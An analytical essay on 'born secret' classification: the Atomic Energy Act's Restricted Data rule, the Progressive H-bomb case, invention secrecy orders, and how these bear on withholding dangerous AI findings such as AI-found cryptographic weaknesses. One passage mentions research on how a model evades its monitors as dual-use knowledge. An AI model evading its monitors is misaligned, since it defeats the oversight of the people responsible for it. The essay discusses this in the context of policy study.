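# Classifying Ideas at Birth: What the Record Teaches about Withholding Dangerous AI Findings

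## What it means to classify an idea at birth

Information is "born secret", or classified at birth, when the law makes it secret from the moment of its creation because of its subject, regardless of who thought of it or whether any official has read it. United States law has one such category, called Restricted Data. Since 1946 the Atomic Energy Acts have put nearly all information about nuclear weapons, and about producing nuclear materials and using them for power, in this category, and it stays secret unless the government declassifies it. A physicist with no government job, government funding or access to secret documents may break the law by explaining their own idea about bomb design to a colleague.

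Under ordinary classification, information starts out unclassified, and an official restricts it only after reading it and deciding that its release would do damage. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for that decision, all of which must hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods and cryptology (the making and breaking of codes). The official must also have reasonable grounds to expect that disclosure would damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information may not classify it. Classification expires after ten years by default and 25 at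 most, with narrow exceptions for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Basic research with no clear relation to national security cannot be classified.

Almost none of this applies to Restricted Data. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that information falls into the category without anyone putting it there, and that the Act gives officials only the power to take it out. The government doesn't have to own the information either. An inventor without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The Act doesn't forbid people to have the idea, only to communicate it to anyone without authorization. Practice is somewhat less strict than the doctrine, since regulations from 1998 require the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary to determine, personally and in writing, that a private person's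 information falls in the category.

The condition about government ownership has become important for artificial intelligence. A joint statement of December 5 from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptology is on the executive order's list, but a result that a private company reaches with its own model on its own computers does not obviously belong to the government or fall under its control. If it does not, an official could not simply classify it, and the government would need some other power, or a new rule, to make it secret by law. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, is considering restrictions, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions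 on AI code-breaking work*. They include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. Two unnamed sources described these proposals, and Reuters could not determine whether the agency means them as formal requirements.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the vocabulary that most later writers use for this danger. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information, whether the information causes the harm directly or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, which do harm in more familiar ways.

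Bostrom sorts these hazards by the form in which information is shared, and three of the types bear directly on secrecy. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and demonstrating that such a bomb is possible adds to the risk. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent fact that is already public. An adversary can choose among many ways of doing harm, and learns something from seeing which ones experts worry about.

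Censors can deal with data hazards by deleting the details. That does little about an idea hazard, because a capable reader will work the details out, which is one reason to restrict a whole subject. Attention hazards are a reason against doing so. An adversary who notices that someone is trying to hide something may infer that it is valuable and look harder for it, so a public rule against discussing a subject also draws attention to it.

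The catalog doesn't show that governments should restrict more information than they do. Bostrom declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are, and he thinks the best response in many cases is to do nothing, because the benefits of information may be so large that societies gather and share too little of it, even counting the hazards.

### Five ways to keep knowledge back

A category rule restricts everything on a subject. The usual alternative is case-by-case review, in which someone reads a particular finding and decides whether and how its authors may share it. Born secrecy is the purest form of category rule, but it is one of several arrangements that keep technical knowledge out of circulation, and people often confuse them. These arrangements differ in what triggers them and whom they bind.

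| Restriction | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Position of someone who finds the same thing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | The subject of the information | Everyone under the country's law | Under the rule from the moment of discovery |
| Secrecy order | Government review of a patent application | The inventor, and others who know of the order | Usually free until that person applies for a patent too |
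| Export control | Transfer of listed goods, software or technical data to a foreign country or person | Anyone who makes the transfer | Needs a license for the transfer, though not for the idea |
| Trade secret | An owner's decision to keep valuable information confidential, and steps to protect it | Employees, partners and anyone who takes it improperly | Free to use and publish it |
| Voluntary withholding | The finder's own judgment that release would do harm | Only those who agree | Free to use and publish it |

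The last column shows how unusual a category rule is. A secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose the content of a patent application, applies to a document that the inventor chose to send to the government. Trade secret law protects an owner against theft and broken promises, but not against a rival who reaches the same result honestly. Only the category rule silences a person who has not signed an agreement, filed an application or sent anything abroad. When the government goes to court to stop such a person from publishing, it asks for a prior restraint, a legal ban imposed before publication rather than a punishment afterwards.

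Trade secrets and voluntary withholding can look identical from outside. An AI company may decline to publish a training method because it fears misuse or because it fears competitors. The difference matters for policy because commercial secrecy covers whatever is profitable, whether or not it is dangerous.

Voluntary withholding has a precedent in physics. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back results on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use them to build a bomb. By Quist's account the attempt failed that year because of communication difficulties, mainly with Frédéric Joliot's French group, and disagreement among the Americans. It succeeded in 1940, when authors held back several important papers. In June a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began to review work on fission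 before publication. Sensitive papers went to a limited number of researchers, and journals would eventually print them with their original dates to preserve the authors' claims to have been first. This was limited disclosure, which means sharing part of a finding, sharing it with selected people, or sharing it after a delay.

The trouble in 1939 illustrates a general problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most mistaken judgment among them tends to decide what happens. If nine laboratories correctly think a result is too dangerous to publish but a tenth wrongly thinks it is harmless, the tenth will publish it for everyone to read.

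The events of late 2026 are harder to place. Reuters, citing sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. A day earlier, VandeHei (2026) had reported the request in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. The pauses were voluntary in the sense that the NSA requested them rather than ordered them. But VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release is probably less free to refuse than Szilard's colleagues were.

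### Findings, models and research

Rejecting a model is different from suppressing a finding. A finding is something a person can know, such as that a certain cipher has a certain flaw or that a certain training method works. It may fit on a page, and an employee can carry it out of the building in memory. A model is a working system. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, form a large file, and anyone with a copy and the hardware can run it. A finding answers one question, but people can use a model to answer many, including some that nobody at the company has thought to ask.

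Withholding a dangerous finding and restricting the model that produced it cannot substitute for each other. If a company hides a flaw in a cipher but sells access to the model that found it, customers may be able to use the model to find the flaw themselves. Restricting the model after publishing the flaw is too late to keep the flaw secret. Anthropic and OpenAI took both kinds of measure. They restricted access to the weaknesses and did not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They also tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

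A pause in research is different, since it prevents the knowledge from coming into existence. Bostrom lists this among the milder responses to an information hazard. A society can invest less in finding something out instead of suppressing what people already know. But a pause also keeps defenders from learning it. The two companies gave this as a reason for testing their models on cryptography, because finding weaknesses early leaves time to replace whatever is vulnerable.

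The NSA's reported proposals cover all of these. Researchers would need clearances, models would come with limits on what commercial users can do, and findings would be subject to a compulsory first look. That first look would combine a category rule with case-by-case review, because the subject alone would trigger the duty to report and an official would then consider the particular result.

AI findings can also be classified by content. A capability finding shows how to make AI systems more powerful, or what dangerous things they can do. An alignment finding concerns how to make AI systems behave as intended, or how they fail to. One paper can contain both kinds. For example, developers can use a study of how a model evades its monitors to fix the weaknesses it describes, but anyone who wants an unmonitored model can copy the same methods.

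### The argument in five premises

The argument for making a whole category of ideas secret needs five premises. Each appears here with the best short case for it.

1. Some ideas do grave harm if they spread. Fission went from a laboratory result in December 1938 to the destruction of two cities in August 1945, with perhaps 200,000 deaths by Bostrom's figure, and nobody can recall an idea of that kind once it is out.

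2. Officials can recognize the danger from the subject alone. The first draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found the line too hard to draw and concluded that atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable. If a new discovery may also need control before anyone has had time to read it, the subject is the only test available.

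3. Secrecy can keep the idea from those who would misuse it for long enough to matter. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would serve very well in a reactor to slow neutrons, as a chain reaction in uranium requires; German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water, and never had enough of it for key experiments.

4. Silence costs less than it saves. When the possible loss is a city, some delay to civilian research is a small price, and an arrangement like Breit's lowers the price further by letting selected researchers go on reading one another's work.

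5. Some body deserves enough trust to draw the line and later to lift it. Only a government can compare a finding with secret intelligence about what its rivals already know, and since 1954 the atomic energy law has required a continuous review of what officials can declassify. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts the point for encryption: in remarks that The Jerusalem Post carried, he called "who sees what when" a decision that the government is right to make.

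A person can reject one of these premises and still favor some kind of secrecy. Someone who doubts only premise 2 does not object to withholding dangerous findings, but will want case-by-case review, in which a competent reader looks at each finding first. Doubts about premise 3 usually start from independent rediscovery, in which people find the same thing without access to the first discoverer's work. If rediscovery comes quickly, effort spent on secrecy may be better spent on defenses. Premise 4 is open to the objection that rules have chilling effects, meaning that people give up lawful and useful work because they fear a rule or cannot tell where it applies. Those who reject premise 5 may still trust scientists to restrain themselves.

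The graphite case is good evidence for premise 3 but poor evidence for a category rule. The physicists knew what they had measured, judged that one result dangerous, and chose to withhold it. They were also lucky, because the American silence would have been worthless if German scientists had measured correctly. Quist says only that the German program might have been significantly different if its scientists had learned of the result.

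Premises 2 and 4 also depend on each other. Suppose a field produces a thousand findings, of which ten are dangerous. If reviewers read all thousand to stop the ten, the reading takes work and delays the findings, and any dangerous one they miss can do harm. A category rule stops all ten, provided that people obey it, but it also withholds the other 990 until somebody releases them. Whether the rule is better depends on how the harm from the ten compares with the usefulness of the 990, how often reviewers would err, and how fast the releases come. If nearly everything in the field were dangerous, the two methods would withhold much the same findings, and the rule would be faster. The weaker the link between subject and danger, the more useful findings the rule holds up for each dangerous one it stops.

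## The atomic energy law and the one court case that tested it

Congress defined the secret category, Restricted Data, in one sentence of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. The category covered "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. The only exception was for data that the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program from the Army, had decided it could publish without "adversely affecting the common defense and security". Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but barely changed this sentence. Quist compares the two versions and finds that the later one added the design of weapons and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", a term that covers plutonium and enriched uranium.

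The definition is broad mainly because of the words "all data." It covers data from private and government laboratories, whether spoken or written, harmless or dangerous. It doesn't specify an author, so on a literal reading it would cover a passage on bomb design that an AI model wrote. An idea is Restricted Data if it concerns one of the listed subjects and the government has not already released it.

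In 1954 Congress made Restricted Data easier to declassify. The Commission could now release data whenever publication carried no "undue risk", a test that Quist considers much less severe than the old one. The 1954 Act also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information, and an official can accept a small risk for the sake of either. Data mainly about the military use of weapons can also be moved to Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this data remains secret, but military personnel can see it with their ordinary clearances.

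Declassification was supposed to be permanent. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) includes a letter from Eric Fygi, a lawyer at the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers. Fygi doubted that the department could take back information it had properly declassified, because one such decision can change the status of thousands of documents. The 1998 regulations partly reopened the question by letting officials classify new information on a subject already declassified, if that new information has not spread widely.

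In 1979, the penalties for communicating Restricted Data depended on the speaker's state of mind. Anyone who intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could go to prison for life. Someone who merely had "reason to believe" that the data would be used that way faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The lesser offense matters to writers and scientists because it requires no disloyal purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a person who was about to break the law. But department witnesses told the committee that merely possessing Restricted Data was no crime, and that private citizens had no duty to submit their writing for clearance. Anyone who made an invention useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy, however, had to report it to the department or apply for a patent.

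### How far Congress meant to reach

Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced the rule to wartime habit in a study that the committee commissioned. Everything about the Manhattan Project, the effort to build the bomb, had been secret, including its existence. According to Hewlett, the definition Congress wrote in 1946 recognized an existing situation, in which all the records were classified and would stay so until somebody acted to release them.

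That explains why the rule covered the government's own papers, but it is much less clear whether Congress also meant to cover the ideas of private people. A bill Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have let the Commission restrict technical information only within the terms of the Espionage Act, the general law against spying. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, objected that the Espionage Act did not forbid people to share militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered. After four months of hearings, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, McMahon's committee dropped the limit and wrote the definition that became law. It also changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

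Patterson's complaint is probably the best evidence that Congress meant the final text to close the gap he described, but it is thin evidence because he was a witness, not a legislator. The atomic energy committee of the New York City Bar Association went through the record in 1967 and found nothing in the reports, testimony or hearings to settle the point. It reasoned that private research of military importance began only after 1954, so Congress had no occasion to think about it. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose article the committee reprinted, went further. She saw considerable evidence that Congress took Restricted Data to mean information the government owned and controlled, and she argued that courts should not read a doubtful power over speech into an unclear statute.

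The senators who wrote the rule did not expect it to work for long. Their report described the secrets as matters of science that other nations "can and will discover", because "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over". Secrecy gave temporary protection that weakened every day, and the senators thought the country's lead would depend on vigorous research.

### Officials open the category

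The Commission took over in January 1947 and inherited hundreds of thousands of documents that needed review before release. It released no substantial amount for more than a year. Hewlett describes laboratory scientists pushing for release and the Commission cautiously giving way, one topic at a time. It first declassified work on radiation instruments, particle accelerators, certain chemical processes and medical research. In August 1948 it released all of mathematics and instrumentation, along with any physical or biological research that did not touch on fission, weapons or the elements heavier than thorium. Work on uranium, plutonium and reactors remained classified.

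When the Commission released a whole topic, it freed future ideas in that area as well as old papers. K. E. Fields, the Commission's general manager, explained to Congress in 1956 that new information in a released area was not born classified.

By then the rule had critics inside the government as well as outside. In 1953 the Commission's own director of classification, J. G. Beckerley, told Congress that it was pointless to withhold reactor data similar to what other nations had published. He wanted to disclose what a reactor core could do but keep secret how it worked. Oscar Ruebhausen, a lawyer speaking for the New York bar, proposed reversing the rule so that atomic data would be "born free" except in categories that Congress named, such as weapons. Three years later an official panel under Robert McKinney recommended limiting the rule to weapons and leaving military reactors to the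 ordinary classification system.

Fields opposed this for the Commission because, under the ordinary system, the Defense Department would decide what to keep secret about the reactors it developed, and a civilian agency would lose a power that Congress had given it alone. His objection had little to do with how dangerous the information was. Congress left the definition as it was. It had already dropped a clause from the House version of the 1954 bill that would have ended secrecy after three years unless officials determined again that the country still needed it.

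The narrowing therefore came from officials using their power to release information, while the statute stayed as broad as ever. One example is controlled fusion, the attempt to get useful power from the reaction that drives the hydrogen bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein discusses it in detail in a history of nuclear secrecy. A reviewer of the book in Inference recalls needing a clearance just to attend a seminar on the subject. A little more than a year later, the government declassified the subject, and American, British and Soviet researchers presented their work together in Geneva. The reviewer thinks the Russians had more to teach the Americans than the other way around. One participant's memory can't settle who was ahead, but it suggests that the Americans had no great lead to protect in this field.

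### Private ideas before 1979

Attorney General Tom Clark advised the Commission in July 1947 that there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover private work, but he also suggested removing doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed the letter to Congress, which did nothing. For most of the next decade, the Commission avoided the problem by keeping research under contracts or access agreements. Companies accepted its secrecy rules in return for its data.

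The Commission could also ask publishers to cut material. It did so in March 1950, when *Scientific American* was about to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. According to Quist, the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies already printed.

The gas centrifuge made the problem harder to avoid. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope that bombs need, and the Commission feared that the method would work cheaply in small plants that a government could hide. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop it. The Commission's staff first proposed a permit that would bind only companies that wanted to see its secret data. They then decided to apply the terms to private centrifuge work whether or not a company wanted the data, and the rule took effect in April 1961. Hewlett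 observes that the Commission was implying that a company could create Restricted Data entirely on its own.

In 1963 the Commission's staff began trying to write this down openly in a draft regulation called Part 26, but after five years the effort failed. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, replied that control over private ideas was a drastic step and that he would have expected Congress to mention it. Of the sections of the Act that the Commission relied on, he said that one only stated a policy, others dealt with contractors and license holders, and the criminal sections seemed to him to be about treason and conspiracy. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, admitted that these arguments had "substantial merit", but answered that the Act had to be read as a whole and in light of the public alarm of 1945 and 1946. The Justice Department eventually agreed to the regulation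 on condition that it not refer to criminal penalties.

The public comments were harsh. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the proposal a prior restraint, and the New York bar found it unconstitutional. Commenters often complained that it was vague, so the Commission's lawyers drafted sharper definitions of what was secret. Other staff then protested that sharp definitions left loopholes. Sharp definitions would have let scientists know in advance whether the rule applied to them, but would have missed the unforeseen discoveries that a vague rule could catch, and those discoveries were the main reason for having a category rule at all.

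The commissioners put the matter off in January 1969 and never issued the regulation. When a Michigan firm, KMS Industries, began work that year on using lasers to set off small fusion reactions, the Commission went back to negotiating contracts that paid nothing and served only to bind the company, with its consent, to secrecy. Quist reports that four companies stopped their centrifuge research in the same decade because the Commission asked them to. No company had yet refused, so no court had ruled on the law.

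### United States v. Progressive

*The Progressive* was a left-wing political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors commissioned an article on nuclear secrecy from Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who had taken a few undergraduate science courses. In a talk on the case, Morland (2005) called himself a nuclear weapons abolitionist. The managing editor, Sam Day, believed that the mystique around the hydrogen bomb did nothing to stop foreign governments and mainly kept Americans from debating the arms race.

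Morland spent six months on the research. He read encyclopedias and the *Congressional Record*, visited weapons factories and museums, and interviewed Department of Energy officials. He also took his ideas to physicists, who told him which were plausible. He had no clearance, and the government never argued that he had seen or stolen classified documents. His article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", explained in words and diagrams how the explosion of an ordinary atomic bomb sets off a separate charge of fusion fuel.

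Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory reviewed a draft of the article in February 1979. Their account is not neutral, because they later helped the defense, but it is unusually candid about what the article contained. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall that the draft included a couple of concepts that had not occurred to them, as well as serious technical errors. It gave no sizes, proportions or precise shapes. They thought that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would arrive at the new ideas, and that a country starting from the article would still need a development program costing billions of dollars. Most of them saw no harm in publication, but George Stanford worried that it might take some of the mystique out of the subject and start research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

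Another reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print it and, when the editors refused, sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors then submitted the final version themselves and asked the department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. The editors declined. On March 9, federal district judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

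The government had lost a similar case eight years earlier, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Its lawyers now argued that Morland's article was different because it was technical rather than historical, and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorized an injunction. No statute had done so in the 1971 case, a gap that Justice Byron White had stressed. The lawyers said it made no difference that Morland had worked out the information himself, because such information was classified at birth. They did not dispute that some of it was already public, but they claimed that facts which are harmless when scattered can become secret once someone selects them and puts them together correctly.

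The magazine's lawyers answered that everything in the article was available to any diligent reader. They relied on *United States v. Heine*, a 1945 appeals court decision about a man who had compiled reports on American aircraft production for Germany from magazines, catalogs and conversations. The court stressed that all of his sources were lawfully open to anyone willing to sift through them. The lawyers also argued that the Act forbade people to "communicate" Restricted Data but did not mention publishing, and that it was far too broad and vague to justify a prior restraint. In any case, they said, the government had not met Justice Potter Stewart's standard from the Pentagon Papers case, which allowed a restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

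Both sides submitted sworn statements from experts. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense and a physicist, stated for the government that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon. Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant, said it went far beyond any earlier publication in identifying the design used in the American stockpile. Hans Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, also supported the government. For the defense, Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, cited concepts already in print, including in an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, a principal inventor of the bomb. Ray Kidder drew on his experience designing such weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to dispute the government's claims.

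Judge Warren had little way to choose between them. He heard no cross-examination and did not adopt a proposal for an independent panel of experts. Morland and the editors turned down security clearances because accepting them would have limited what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances, so they could not tell their clients what they learned.

On March 26 the judge granted a preliminary injunction. According to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), he was disappointed because he had hoped to avoid a situation that might set "a dangerous precedent". Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might give a medium-sized nation "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He found concepts in it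 that he could not find in the public realm, and thought Morland's skill in separating relevant information from irrelevant had to be recognized. He believed the public could debate nuclear policy without technical details. He compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, and reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to deaths on an awesome scale, while wrongly stopping it would curtail some freedom of expression.

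This reasoning is weakest where it moves from "could" to "surely". Judge Warren found that the article could possibly help some country develop a bomb faster. Stewart's standard required certain and immediate damage, and the harm from a bomb that a foreign state might build some years sooner is neither. Warren instead multiplied a small probability by an enormous loss. That is a sensible way to think about catastrophe, but it would justify suppressing almost any technical writing about weapons of mass destruction.

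### How the case ended

The government lost control of the secret over the summer. A researcher for the ACLU found a 1956 report on weapons development, with details of hydrogen bomb design, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. In June Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put the information in the public domain, and he kept the injunction in place.

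Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons, wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. Hansen had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. He sent the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. Hansen had not seen Morland's article, but his letter set out a design of his own. He sent copies to several newspapers. The government obtained a court order against the *Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley. On September 16 the *Madison Press Connection*, which was under no order, printed the letter.

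The government dropped its case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on October 1, and Morland's article appeared in November. In a settlement the following September, the government released about 95 percent of the sealed court papers and promised not to prosecute anyone. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000, and Warren refused to remove his orders from the record.

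The injunction lasted about six months, and no higher court ever reviewed it. Warren ruled that the Act was neither vague nor overbroad, and that to "communicate" includes to publish, but he never directly addressed whether an idea can be secret at birth. Commentators disagree about the opinion's value as precedent. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, holds that it continues to provide precedent, while the House Committee on Government Operations called its value unclear. The committee seems closer to right, since a preliminary ruling by one trial judge binds no other court. The Department of Energy told the committee that the law had served as "an effective legal mechanism" and needed no major overhaul. When Representative Paul McCloskey suggested at a hearing that the threat of the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself, Fygi replied that this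 "may very well be true".

### Could officials tell which facts were secret?

The second premise of the case for secrecy is that officials can recognize danger from the subject alone. The Progressive affair supports this premise when only the subject is considered. Hydrogen bomb design is an obvious candidate for control, and the newspapers that at first sympathized with the judge had not read the article.

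The premise is weak below that level. Officials had to read Morland's article before they could say which parts were secret, and they judged those parts by how he had combined them. A writer who knows that bombs are a sensitive subject still can't know which combination of published facts officials will consider secret unless he tries one out on them, as Hansen's contest invited people to do. The government also didn't reliably know what it had already released. It had shelved a weapons report in a public library and allowed Teller's diagram into an encyclopedia. Its affidavits then confirmed that Morland was broadly right, a fact that DeVolpi and colleagues say nobody could have deduced from public information. When they wrote to a senator to complain about this, the department classified their letter. Periodicals printed it in full anyway, and it remained officially secret for months, even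 though the department told a reporter that it was no longer trying to control it.

In fairness to the rule, a system that relied on reading first might have missed the article. No law required Morland to submit it, and the department saw it only because a professor disapproved and the editors wanted their facts checked. Once officials had read it, the category gave them legal grounds to act against a private author, which the ordinary classification system did not. The Act was more useful to them for stopping material they had already examined than for recognizing it.

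### The case for nuclear secrecy

Defenders of the rule can reply that slowing the spread of the bomb is worth such embarrassments. The Department of Energy made this argument to the committee in 1980, calling the concept as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. *A bomb that backfired*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Morland's later book, suggested that he might have done a monstrous disservice to the cause he meant to help. Even DeVolpi and colleagues, who wanted the Act to stop covering private deductions, accept that secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous technology and that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons is in everyone's interest.

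It is hard to establish how much secrecy slowed other countries in building the bomb, because those without the secrets usually also lacked nuclear material, money, skilled engineers or the wish to have one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 centered on safeguards on materials, which the House Committee on Government Operations took as a concession that the knowledge was, for practical purposes, already public. The committee also quoted the journalist William Sweet's observation that the interval between a country's first atomic bomb and its first hydrogen bomb had tended to shrink since 1945, with France as an exception. The shrinking interval suggests that secrecy, if it delayed later entrants at all, delayed them less over time.

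It is also hard to credit the category rule in particular, because government laboratories and their contractors produced most of the detailed knowledge of how to build weapons, and ordinary classification could have protected that. The category rule added control over private ideas. The best case for its having done some good is therefore the centrifuge, a compact and easily hidden technology that was in private hands, and companies stopped work on it when the Commission asked. Yet private firms in Western Europe had done much of the research that made the centrifuge attractive, and American law couldn't silence them.

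Since 1998 the government has used its power over private ideas more sparingly. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy made the first personal determination under the 1998 regulations, ruling that certain privately generated information about SILEX was Restricted Data. SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) enriches uranium with laser light that acts on one isotope and leaves the other alone. The choice of target is easy to understand, because any cheaper way to enrich uranium revives the fear that the Commission had about centrifuges in 1960.

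The Secretary's signature did not change the information's legal status, because the information was born secret, but in practice it marked when the government identified what was secret and told someone so. The 1998 regulations tell officials not to classify nuclear information when there is significant doubt about the need, which in effect adds case-by-case review to a rule that covers a whole category. Quist sees a similar tension between doctrine and practice here, and doubts that the Act allows this discretion, because under the Act officials can only release such information.

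The department has also become less inclined to go to court. When the physicist Kenneth Ford published a memoir, *Building the H Bomb*, in 2015, the department's reviewers objected to parts of the text. History News Network reported that they did not try to compel changes or interfere with publication.

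## Secrecy orders, voluntary review and the disputes over academic cryptography

For private inventions outside nuclear energy, the government relies on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which works through the patent system. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a period of years in return for disclosing it. Under a secrecy order, the inventor may not disclose the invention and the government withholds the patent. Congress first allowed such orders in 1917, but only in wartime. It dropped that condition in 1940, and the 1951 Act carried the power into peacetime.

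The House Committee on Government Operations reported in 1980 that patent examiners with security clearances compared every application with lists of sensitive technology supplied by the defense agencies, and showed possible matches to those agencies. If the head of an agency believed that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order. The office could point out that someone had already published the invention, but it couldn't refuse. In fiscal 1979 it received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those 243 applications, 200 already carried classification markings when they arrived and 43, about one in every 2,500 applications received, did not.

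The procedure is much the same now. According to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025), the office must issue an order once an agency head decides that disclosure would be detrimental. The mildest orders forbid only export and the strictest treat the application as classified, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a collection of records from the Federation of American Scientists, a group that follows government secrecy. Inventors get little warning because the government hasn't released its current criteria, as the federation noted when it reported the 2018 figures.

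An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. For 27 years the agency didn't have to renew orders, because the Act kept them in force during any national emergency, and the one that President Truman proclaimed in December 1950 had that effect until March 1979. Some orders stayed in place after the reasons for them had gone. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, partly because the technology had moved on, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained until February 1975. An inventor who willfully discloses an invention under an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may lose the patent. By 1980 the government had never prosecuted anyone for this.

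An inventor who objects to a secrecy order must first petition the Patent Office and can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each order ended before the Secretary ruled. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. *Your patent sucks*, by a patent attorney (Hansen, 2026), describes a similar position today, in which an inventor can go to court for compensation but not to have the order lifted. A law student's article, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), proposes telling inventors more about which kinds of invention are most at risk of an order and giving judges better ways to examine the orders.

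Compensation has been hard to get. Inventors filed 29 claims with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, roughly one for every thousand orders, and the department denied ten outright. Defense agencies argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only possible buyer and didn't use the invention. Inventors who could have sold to civilians have trouble proving a loss, because the order prevents the sales that would show what the invention was worth. David Pelton Moore, who had developed an explosive bound with rubber, testified that a 1956 order ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing the explosive. Nobody ever told him which agency had asked for the order. In 2015, two inventors who had sued the Air Force settled for $63,000. Economic research on the wartime orders suggests that they also held back later inventions by other people.

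### How many orders bind private inventors

In February 2026, Hansen reported 6,543 orders in force, the latest count available. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists Patent Office figures showing 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016).

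Officials call an order on a private inventor a "John Doe" order. The Patent Office issued 21 of these in fiscal 2020, 29 in 2021, one in 2022, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. Hansen reports 18 for 2025, which makes 94 in six years. These figures cover only new orders, so they don't show how many of the 6,543 orders in force bind private inventors.

The Act therefore affects few outsiders. It does not cover a mathematician who publishes a theorem without seeking a patent, or a company that finds a flaw in a cipher and keeps it to itself. The NSA now makes little use of the Act, having sponsored no new orders from 2020 to 2023 and two in 2024. In 1978, however, it was responsible for the two orders that did most to make the Act controversial.

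### The Meyer letter and the orders of 1978

Until the 1970s, the NSA had a near monopoly on American cryptology. Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle, working at Stanford, then developed public-key cryptography, which lets people publish the key that encrypts a message and keep the key that decrypts it secret. British government cryptographers had found the idea earlier but kept it secret. Banks and computer companies needed ways to protect data, and university researchers began to publish on cryptography.

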